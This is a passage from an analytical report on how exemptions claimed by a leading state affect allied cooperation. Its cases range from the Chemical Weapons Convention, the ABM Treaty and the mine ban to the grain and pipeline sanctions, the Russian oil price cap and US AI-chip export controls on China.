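The United States provoked a stronger reaction by declaring its chemical industry sites late than by claiming exemptions. It should have declared them in 1997 but did not do so until May 2000, because Congress was slow to pass the law and federal agencies disputed who should run the system. In the meantime, OPCW inspectors could not make routine visits to American companies, so they went to European ones. In 1999, according to Tucker, the European states refused further inspections until the United States complied.

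This is the clearest case of reciprocity in the convention's history. The Europeans withheld the same thing as the Americans and stated their condition for resuming, without claiming a permanent exemption or threatening to leave. They refused about two years after the missed deadline, because every inspection that did not happen in the United States meant more inspections in Europe. The American veto on challenge inspections did not add to Europe's burden, because nobody had requested a challenge inspection.

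Industry inspections recovered after the United States submitted its declaration. The OPCW carried out about 140 in 2000 and had completed 524 in total by February 2004. But American officials then drew the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm that banned chemicals were absent. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same companies repeatedly.

Members also weakened inspections collectively. They let host governments copy everything in an inspector's notebooks and computers, and keep recording equipment that the hosts said contained unrelated information. Tucker thinks the United States was either unable or unwilling to block these changes. It may have lost the leverage to do so, but many governments had their own secrets to protect, and the American officials restricting access to plants shared that concern.

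### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In 1992, some of those involved expected members to request at least three or four challenge inspections a year in the early period of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

The American veto could have made it easier for other countries to justify refusing inspections. The United States would have struggled to insist on inspecting Iran while reserving the right to turn inspectors away. Tucker therefore proposed that President George W. Bush promise not to use the veto, so that a challenged country could not claim the same right. Asada also thinks the United States may have feared that another country would request an inspection in retaliation. The veto reduced the risk to American secrets,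 but using it would have breached the treaty.

Most of Asada's other explanations are unrelated to the exemption and also apply to countries without a veto. Requesting a challenge inspection could reveal intelligence sources, and if inspectors found nothing, the public might take that as proof of innocence. The United States may also have had diplomatic reasons not to confront a particular suspect. Britain argued that members should use challenge inspections regularly because they would not deter anyone otherwise, but it never requested one either.

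China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia also opposed the challenge inspection procedure, arguing that a member must exhaust consultations before requesting an inspection. Asada rejects this reading because the treaty text preserves the right to request one at any time. The disagreement predates the American law, although in 2001 Tucker described the argument as recent. In 1989 developing countries opposed a British proposal for milder inspections that would not have required an accusation.

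Members have also found other ways to investigate. In the decade to 2025, the OPCW sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These missions let it respond to suspected attacks without a formal challenge, but did not let it search any site a member chose. The American exemption is therefore at most a minor reason for the lack of challenge inspections.

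The ban itself has lasted. The convention grew from 143 members in early 2001 to 193 by December 2025, and the OPCW completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Some members have been accused of keeping or using chemical weapons, but there is little sign that the American law led them to do so. Since the United States was still destroying its weapons, its exemption gave other members little reason to rearm.

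### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for defences against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. If neither country could stop a retaliatory strike, neither could safely attack first, and neither would need to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

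In 1985 the Reagan administration first tried to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, announcing a broader reading that would have allowed tests of space-based defences using new technologies. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was violating the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. It admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty remained in force after both episodes.

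The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. His administration argued that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that parties have disagreed about whether such withdrawals are legitimate.

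Russia had begun to react before the United States gave notice. Its parliament approved START II, a treaty banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads, in April 2000, but made the treaty's entry into force depend on the ABM Treaty. When Bush announced the withdrawal, President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. On 14 June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II.

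The loss of START II mattered because a land-based missile with several warheads is both a powerful weapon and a valuable target, which gives each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. Russia kept such missiles and later deployed a new type, the Yars. The United States still removed the extra warheads from its own. START II might have failed even without the withdrawal, because it had never entered into force and the US Senate had not approved the accompanying agreements that Russia required.

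Russia did not build up its forces straight away. It was short of money, its Soviet-era missiles were ageing, and the new American defences were small. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, while Russia was allowed 1,550 deployed warheads under New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. Russia warned at the signing that it might leave the treaty if American defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces.

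In March 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and the Avangard, a warhead that manoeuvres as it glides. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty almost sixteen years earlier. This is plausible, since the weapons' main attraction is that they could get past missile defences. But Russia also had old missiles to replace, and Soviet engineers had worked on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force. The withdrawal probably strengthened the case for these weapons without being the only reason for them.

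Russia thus abandoned a related treaty within a day, but took much longer to respond by arming. In 2005, warhead numbers were falling and a new treaty was in place, so an observer might have concluded that the American withdrawal had done no harm. By 2018 the withdrawal was easier to blame, but its effects had become harder to separate from those of other disputes, such as NATO's enlargement and Russia's seizure of Crimea.

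### Leaving the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia, China and India, never joined. In the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for changes including an exception for South Korea, a delay before some of the rules applied, and an easier way to withdraw. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign. More than 160 other states have joined.

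On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, saying that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too, citing the long-term threat from Russia. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations.

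| State | Joined | Parliament approved exit | Notified the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

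A common threat explains the withdrawals better than each one prompting the next. All five states border Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and was using mines there on a large scale. Members farther away did not withdraw. Finland was already reviewing its membership in late 2024, before the four ministers recommended withdrawal. Lithuania had also decided in 2024 to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, which none of the other four had joined.

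The five governments did influence one another. Leaving a humanitarian treaty damages a country's reputation, and the damage is smaller when others leave too. That would explain why four ministers announced their recommendation together, and it may have made Finland's decision easier. But this is closer to coordination among states that already wanted to leave than to one state's exit persuading another to follow.

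Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty when its neighbours left. Its foreign minister argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is short, about 200 kilometres against Finland's 1,340, and Norway had hosted the negotiations on the ban. So the threat from Russia and the withdrawal of other states were not enough to make every exposed state leave.

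Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound by the convention until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. Other members objected that the convention has no provision for suspension. The ban on wartime withdrawal was meant to hold members to the rule when they would most want to break it, but it also gave Ukraine's neighbours an incentive to leave while they were still at peace.

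Russia's absence from the convention left its neighbours vulnerable, because they were giving up a weapon that Russia remained free to use. All five had joined despite this, but after Russia invaded Ukraine they were no longer willing to accept the risk. Russian membership might not have been enough to reassure them. Russia belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet in 2024 the United States accused it of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

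The five states have stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention despite that accusation. Chemical weapons would add little to their defences, while mines can slow an army crossing a long land border. A state's decision to leave a treaty therefore appears to depend more on how useful the banned weapon would be to it than on whether its adversary is cheating.

American absence from the treaty probably mattered less. In November 2024, four months before the ministers' recommendation, the United States approved the supply of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. It was not exempting itself from a rule it had accepted, but its decision may have reduced the stigma attached to mines. The decision also left Washington poorly placed to urge its allies to remain. However, the ministers' stated reason was the threat from Russia and Belarus, which American membership would not have removed.

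The five states decided to withdraw about three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they withdrew lawfully before rearming. In 2025, officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland said their countries planned to produce mines.

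## Exempting one's own trade from sanctions

Countries that impose economic sanctions together face much the same problem as the members of a denial agreement. Each gives up trade with the target country, and the target suffers less if one of them keeps trading. CoCom's members wanted to keep particular goods out of Soviet hands, whereas a sanctions coalition wants to punish the target for something it has done, such as invading a neighbour. Stopping almost any trade can serve that purpose, so the members have to choose which trade to stop, and each would like the burden to fall on its partners' exports.

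A government can spare its own trade by leaving certain goods out of the sanctions or by granting licences. Most governments exempt food and medicine for humanitarian reasons, which also suits the countries that export them. The US Treasury issues specific licences to individual applicants, and general licences that let anyone carry out a certain type of transaction, usually until a set date. News reports often call general licences waivers, but the United States grants them alone, whereas every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree to the Indian waiver.

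### The grain embargo

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped American grain sales to the Soviet Union beyond the 8 million tonnes a year that an existing agreement allowed. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) describes how other exporters responded. Eight days after the announcement, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina promised to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina's agriculture minister then declared that the country would not take part, and in April Argentina signed a five-year supply agreement. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, as he had promised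 in his campaign.

The other exporters broke their promises while American farmers were still giving up sales, much as CoCom's members had loosened their China controls while the United States banned all trade with China. Argentina had no American exemption to resent, and the price it was offered is enough to explain its sales. So the resumption of American sales did not cause the coalition's collapse. But farm products made up most of what the United States sold to the Soviet Union, and Reagan lifted the restrictions on them just as he was starting to press European governments to give up a large project of their own.

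### The pipeline dispute

The Soviet Union was planning a 4,500-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe from 1984. European firms won contracts for the pipes and compressor stations, and European governments subsidised the loans. Interest rates were as low as 7.8 per cent, about half the market rate, according to *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, a paper opposing the project by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The Reagan administration's main objection was that NATO allies would come to depend on Soviet gas, which Moscow could threaten to cut off in a crisis. Reagan did not persuade the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, or the French president, François Mitterrand. He made the case to both at the Ottawa summit in July 1981, and to Schmidt again the following January, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

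In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and Reagan responded by banning American companies from supplying pipeline equipment. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment that foreign firms made under licence from American companies. This affected several European firms that were building turbines for the compressor stations under licence, using parts designed by General Electric. It also applied to contracts those firms had already signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982) notes that these policies strained the alliance.

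All four of the main European governments involved refused to go along.

| Country | Interest in the pipeline | Response to the June 1982 controls |
|---|---|---|
| France | Had agreed in January 1982 to buy gas; firms were making compressors and turbine parts | Told firms on 22 July to honour their contracts, and in August requisitioned the American-owned company Dresser France to make it deliver |
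| Italy | Still negotiating over gas; the state-owned Nuovo Pignone was building 57 turbines | Announced on 24 July that Italian firms would honour their contracts |
| Britain | Was not buying the gas; John Brown was building 21 turbines | Ordered firms on 2 August to disregard the American controls |
| West Germany | Largest buyer of the gas; AEG-Kanis was building 47 turbines | Issued no formal order, but backed the firms that delivered |

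The Spectator (1982) described Britain that week as the latest of several European partners to tell its companies to ignore the embargo. Months earlier, West Germany had approved 1.2 billion marks in guarantees for exports to the Soviet Union in the weeks after NATO members threatened sanctions over Poland, according to *U.S. urges harder line*, a newspaper report from early 1982. Schmidt said the gas deal would go through however much "squawking" he heard.

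Washington cut off American oil and gas technology to firms that delivered equipment for the pipeline. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the pipeline controls. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their dependence on Soviet energy, sign no new gas contracts during the study, strengthen CoCom's controls and coordinate their lending to the Soviet Union. France replied that it was not a party to this agreement. The European firms delivered their turbines, and Siberian gas began to reach Western Europe through the new pipeline in 1984.

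### Did the grain sales change Europe's response?

Europeans had an obvious complaint, because the United States was selling its own main export to the Soviet Union while forbidding them to sell theirs. The British were angry about the wheat sales, and the comparison between grain and gas was common enough for the Heritage Foundation to attack it. Its *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* argued that gas sales would bring Moscow large amounts of hard currency and so free resources for its armed forces. American officials added that grain purchases had the opposite effect because they used up hard currency. But imported grain also spared the Soviet Union from putting more of its own resources into farming, so the distinction was less clear than they suggested.

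The American position was weakest on existing contracts. On 30 July 1982 Reagan extended the US–Soviet grain agreement for another year. That autumn, during a congressional election campaign, farm-state legislators secured protection from new controls for farmers' existing export contracts, according to *From consensus to conflict* (Jentleson 1984). European governments were asking for the same protection for their own firms.

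Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, argues that Washington's reluctance to bear the costs damaged its credibility and decided the outcome of the pipeline sanctions. But the United States did bear some costs, such as Caterpillar's loss of a large order for pipelaying machines to Komatsu of Japan. The Heritage Foundation's *Is the Soviet Gas Pipeline a Steel Noose?* also complained that the US Chamber of Commerce had supported the pipeline. More importantly, the Europeans' conduct suggests that they would have resisted the sanctions even if the United States had not been selling grain to the Soviet Union.

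West Germany already wanted the pipeline before the United States resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union. Schmidt discussed it with Soviet leaders in Moscow in mid-1980, during Carter's embargo. About a week before Reagan extended the grain agreement, France and Italy announced that they would defy the pipeline sanctions. The extension therefore cannot have provoked them, although they already knew that American grain was on its way to Soviet ports.

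The way the dispute ended suggests that the grain sales were not the Europeans' main grievance. They settled when Washington withdrew its claim to control European firms, without demanding a change in the grain sales or compensation for them. The United States continued to sell grain, and in 1983 it signed a new long-term agreement with the Soviet Union. European governments also did not loosen other controls in retaliation. They kept to CoCom's ban on exceptions for the Soviet Union throughout the dispute and tightened parts of its list soon afterwards.

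Commercial interest explains West Germany's response well, since it was the largest buyer of the gas and had a great deal of equipment to sell. It explains Britain's less fully. Britain was not buying the gas, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was so hostile to the Kremlin that The Christian Science Monitor's *Seeing the Soviet Union through different ends of the pipeline* called her "positively Reaganesque". John Brown's jobs mattered to her government, but so did the principle that American law should not govern British companies. The European Community's formal protest of 12 August 1982 also challenged Washington's right to regulate firms in Europe. American controls on chips made in other countries have since met the same objection. A few years after the dispute, the National Academies panel found that Washington also hindered cooperation on export controls by imposing political sanctions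 without proper consultation.

The grain sales made the European refusal easier to defend in public and may have hardened it. There is little evidence that they had a greater effect, because the Europeans would have had a commercial motive and a legal grievance even without the sales.

### Does bearing the cost win partners?

A single dispute is not enough to establish whether states that lead sanctions generally attract more support when they bear some of the economic cost. Martin's study of 99 sanctions cases found that costly measures were associated with high levels of cooperation. It sorted cooperation into four levels and used ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes. Its cost variable indicates how expensive the leading state's strategy was, but Martin's theory is about how embarrassing it would be for that state to back down, which the variable does not directly measure.

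Martin also modelled the number of countries that joined each set of sanctions and found contagion, meaning one country's participation made others more likely to join. But the estimates were imprecise. For every combination of costs and institutional support that Martin reported, the likely range included a coalition of just one country.

*Coercive cooperation* (Martin, 1992), which includes the pipeline embargo as one of four case studies, concludes that a leader's commitments are credible mainly when it accepts heavy costs and involves international institutions. The pipeline controls fit that conclusion, since Reagan had exempted grain and acted without the allies' consent. Martin also argues that Europeans had reason to doubt American threats because Congress was unlikely to support an escalation into a trade war. American companies were lobbying Congress to relax the controls, and members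 had introduced bills to end them.

Drezner instead asked whether sanctions with more partners win larger concessions from the target. The study covers 110 cases between 1914 and 1990, leaving out disputes that ended through military force. Of these, 61 involved no cooperation and only ten involved significant cooperation. Drezner scored the target's concessions from 0 to 4 and cooperation from 1 to 4, then estimated how the two were related while controlling for factors such as the cost of the sanctions to each side and the target's earlier relations with the leading state.

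Without the backing of an international organisation, each step up in cooperation among the sanctioning countries was associated with smaller concessions from the target (a coefficient of −0.594, significant at the 1 per cent level). With such backing, more cooperation was associated with larger concessions. Drezner argues that a target facing an informal coalition expects it to fall apart and waits, as the Soviet Union did successfully during the grain embargo. An organisation reassures members that the others are holding firm, can compensate wavering members, and helps governments resist exporters at home.

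In Drezner's model, an informal coalition at the highest level of cooperation scores 1.78 lower than a single country on the underlying index of concessions, while the same coalition backed by an organisation scores 0.48 higher. To make up the 1.78, the sanctions would have to cost the target a further 8.7 per cent of its national product. Informal coalitions at the highest level of cooperation did cost their targets more, an average of 3.3 per cent of national product against 1.0 per cent for single countries. But only ten cases reached that level, and some of those were backed by an organisation, so the estimate for a large informal coalition rests on a handful of episodes.

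Drezner found that sanctions that cost the leading state more went with smaller concessions from the target, perhaps because leaders accept high costs mainly in the hardest disputes. This is compatible with Martin's finding that accepting costs attracts partners, because a leader could win partners and still get less from the target. However, a separate test by Drezner on 115 cases does conflict with Martin's finding. It showed no significant link between the leading state's costs and the amount of cooperation it received, and the estimate was slightly negative. Drezner measured costs as a share of national product, included cases from before 1945 and controlled for different factors than Martin did, and any of these choices could explain the disagreement.

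Coalitions do better in more recent data. Among 1,325 sanctions and threats of sanctions between 1945 and 2005, multilateral efforts succeeded in 56 per cent of cases and unilateral ones in 35 per cent. In the same data, states that had shown more commitment to their earlier sanctions were more likely to find partners for new ones. This indirectly supports the idea that a leader that habitually makes exceptions will have more trouble recruiting allies. The support is only indirect because none of this research measures exemptions. A leader that spared one industry but bore heavy costs in others would still be counted as having accepted sacrifice.

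### Russian oil and the lower price cap

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's income without removing its oil from the world market. From the start, the EU exempted pipeline oil bought by Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and the United States exempted Japan's oil imports from Sakhalin-2, a Russian project partly owned by Japanese companies.

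In July 2025 the EU and Britain decided to lower the cap to $47.60 from September. The Trump administration kept the limit at $60, so an American insurer could cover a cargo sold at $55 a barrel while a British insurer had to refuse it. The other partners, Canada, Japan and Australia, adopted the lower figure even though the United States, the leading member, would not. The EU reduced its cap again, to $44.10, from February 2026.

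European governments had strong reasons to lower the cap without American support, since Russia's war threatens Europe more directly than it does the United States. The American refusal also did little to weaken the lower cap, because British and European firms insure most of the world's tankers and Greek owners operate many of them. Europe was in effect the leading member for this measure, and American firms could win little business from European competitors by staying at $60.

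The members that sought exemptions were those with the most to lose. Hungary and Slovakia, whose refineries are built around Russian pipeline oil, obtained their exemption from the EU in 2022. The United States was then leading the effort to tighten sanctions and had not yet changed its conduct, so they cannot have been copying an American carve-out or protesting against one. Who asked for exemptions, and when, is better evidence of commercial interest than anything the two governments said.

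India, which was outside the sanctions coalition, explicitly appealed to unfairness in August 2025. When Trump threatened it with higher tariffs for buying Russian oil, its foreign ministry replied, accurately, that the United States still imported Russian uranium, palladium and fertiliser. But India had been buying large amounts of Russian crude since 2022 because it was cheap, and the American imports later gave it an answer to criticism.

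### American sanctions and American licences

The United States cited other countries' exemptions as a reason to hold back its own sanctions. In September 2025 Trump said he would impose major sanctions on Russia once all NATO countries had stopped buying its oil. Although they had not, in October he sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, a week after Britain did. These sanctions were harsher than the price cap because foreign banks that dealt with either company risked losing access to the dollar.

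Washington soon licensed dealings with Rosneft's German subsidiaries, which own parts of several refineries, to protect Germany's fuel supply. In November Trump exempted Hungary from the sanctions on Russian energy for a year, although it was one of the buyers he had complained about. Like the waivers for Taiwanese and South Korean chip factories in China, both exemptions favoured partners and so gave them little cause to retaliate. The Treasury also allowed certain dealings with Lukoil's foreign businesses. *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil* (Euronews, 2026) reported a further extension in October 2026, and *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027* (Lester, 2026) identifies two licences, covering Lukoil International GmbH and other Lukoil entities.

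The exemptions of 2026 were broader. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz in response to American and Israeli strikes, oil prices soared, and in March the Treasury issued a 30-day licence for Russian crude and fuel already at sea. The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reports that the Treasury renewed the licence in April and May and let it lapse on 17 June. Trump explained that "we're not looking to impede the oil" and that supplies were moving through the strait again. Some European allies criticised the licence.

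On 9 October the Treasury issued another licence, allowing the sale, delivery and import of Russian diesel until early April 2027. Three Democratic senators objected that the licence weakened pressure on Moscow, according to *U.S. authorizes Russian diesel transactions through April 2027* (2026).

These licences put more strain on the coalition than the refusal to lower the price cap did, because they let Russia sell more freely at a time of high prices. They are also harder to learn from, because a fuel shortage makes restraint harder for every member at once. A European government that relaxed its own rules on Russian fuel might be responding to prices at home rather than to Washington. Resentment of the licences would be the likelier explanation if a government with ample supplies relaxed its rules or loosened controls unrelated to oil. If the governments that gave way were again those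 most dependent on Russian fuel, as in 2022, commercial interest would explain their conduct better.

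## Selling what allies were asked to withhold: AI chips and China

In July 2025, the United States agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume sales to China. It did so while bargaining over trade, after spending most of the previous three years pressing the Netherlands and Japan to give up their own sales to China. When it licensed Russian oil in 2026, it could cite a worldwide fuel shortage, but it had no such emergency to cite for the chip sales.

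The two allies had agreed to withhold machines that make advanced chips. The United States still restricts its own exports of those machines, but its carve-out allows sales of finished chips to China. Controls on the machines and on the chips are both meant to limit the computing power China can use for AI, so the American sales undercut the purpose of the allies' controls without breaking the rule the allies accepted.

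### Controls on chips and on the machines that make them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip rule scored each chip by multiplying how many trillion operations it could perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with. Regulators later named this score total processing performance. A chip that scored 4,800 or more, and could exchange data quickly with other chips, needed a licence that officials would normally refuse. Nvidia's main AI chip of the time, the A100, scored 4,992.

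The equipment rule cost American firms substantial revenue. Lam Research, a Californian toolmaker, told investors that it expected to lose between $2 billion and $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. American officials acknowledged that the controls would lose their effect if other countries did not join, and they argued that allies should follow because American firms had borne the cost first. In Martin's theory of sanctions, a leader makes its requests credible by bearing costs itself.

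Washington most needed Dutch cooperation, because the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength, but factories can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so the dispute is about DUV machines and their maintenance.

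In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment, but they published no text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced DUV machines in September. Neither government named China. According to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), the Dutch criticised the American restrictions that year before adopting their own, which they have since tightened several times. They took over the licensing of two older DUV models in September 2024 and added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

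The Netherlands and Japan had a reason besides fairness to keep their export controls. When the United States extended its own controls to more foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters because their governments already had controls. Either government would have risked losing that exemption if it had dropped its controls.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits. It scores 2,368, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained AI models. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then announced in July that it would approve sales. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* describes the approval as given in exchange for China easing export restrictions on certain rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.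 In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200 and raised the government's share to 25 per cent. The H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would consider applications to sell such chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Exporters had to show, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short. One policy institute estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips.

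Far fewer H200s have reached China than the million that the rule might allow. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that this count included Hong Kong. By 19 August two Chinese technology companies, ByteDance and Tencent, had each received about 10,000, and a few others expected similar shipments soon, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, the two companies' chips are about 2 per cent of the million.

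Beijing did much of the limiting of chip deliveries to mainland China by approving imports through its own case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could therefore gain more computing power from the American decision than deliveries to the mainland suggest, by using data centres abroad.

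### The case for selling, and the reply

Administration officials defended the H20 sales on two grounds. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the chip was no longer state of the art and that China might already have an equivalent. If so, withholding it would cost Nvidia revenue and deny China little. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and every order Nvidia wins leaves Huawei, its main Chinese rival, with less revenue to spend on better chips.

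Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies replied that even older chips are useful in quantity, and that about 2,700 H20s would match a supercomputer. It is also harder to claim that China already had an equivalent to the H200, which is why buyers there wanted it.

A larger weakness of the dependence argument is that the Chinese government can decide how dependent its companies become. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed imports of the H200, and by August 2026, James writes, domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. Washington could still hope that chip sales would slow Huawei a little. But because China limits its purchases to protect its own industry, it will probably buy foreign chips only while it is short of computing power, when they are most useful to it.

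Defenders of the sales can answer that China will depend on American chips for longer if it cannot make good ones itself, which is a reason to withhold the machines. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Selling chips while withholding machines is therefore consistent, but it divides the burden unevenly. Nvidia gains a market, the US government takes a quarter of the revenue, and toolmakers, including American ones, give up sales.

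### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would require American officials to negotiate with allies that make key chipmaking equipment, especially the Netherlands and Japan, to get them to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. If an ally did not adopt them by a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports.

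The bill claims jurisdiction over foreign machines mainly through their components. The United States already regulates some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The bill would extend this to foreign machines with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to come from American designs, software or equipment. That would cover nearly all modern machinery. The bill would also require licences for servicing machines that Chinese factories already own.

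Later in the month that the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was introduced, its sponsor offered a substitute in committee that gave allies more time than the original text (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | As introduced | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|
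| Officials list the equipment and Chinese factories to control | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Allies align their controls | Within 150 days | Within 240 days |
| One extension, if allies are making progress | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply the listed factories | Refused | Normally refused |
| Expiry of the act | After five years | After five years |

Under both texts, the Commerce Department could lift its controls on an ally that aligned its own controls with American ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls. Neither text offers allies anything if the United States weakens its controls on chips. The substitute also forbids officials to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

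That provision reflects the sponsors' complaint about fairness. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Rep. Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts said that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". The United States leads the coalition and has the stricter controls on this equipment, and its firms resent the sales that allied firms can still make. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* similarly describes the bill as meant to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers, but warns that its breadth raises serious questions for European allies.

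Congress has also tried to limit the American carve-out. The AI Overwatch Act would write the existing ban on the most advanced chips into law. It would allow sales of other advanced chips to China only if they did not help its military or reduce American supply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), although Sacks opposed it as a restriction on the president. According to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026), a version added in July to a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill would shorten the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, from two years to 18 months.

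The committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, the latest vote on the bill itself. American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the bill, wrote that a stronger version was reportedly in the same Senate package. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The war in Iran decided both defence votes, so they reveal little about support for chip controls.

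In late November Congress was still negotiating whether to add the MATCH Act to the final defence bill, and press accounts again gave the deadline for allies as 150 days. By 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

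### What the Dutch and the Japanese have said

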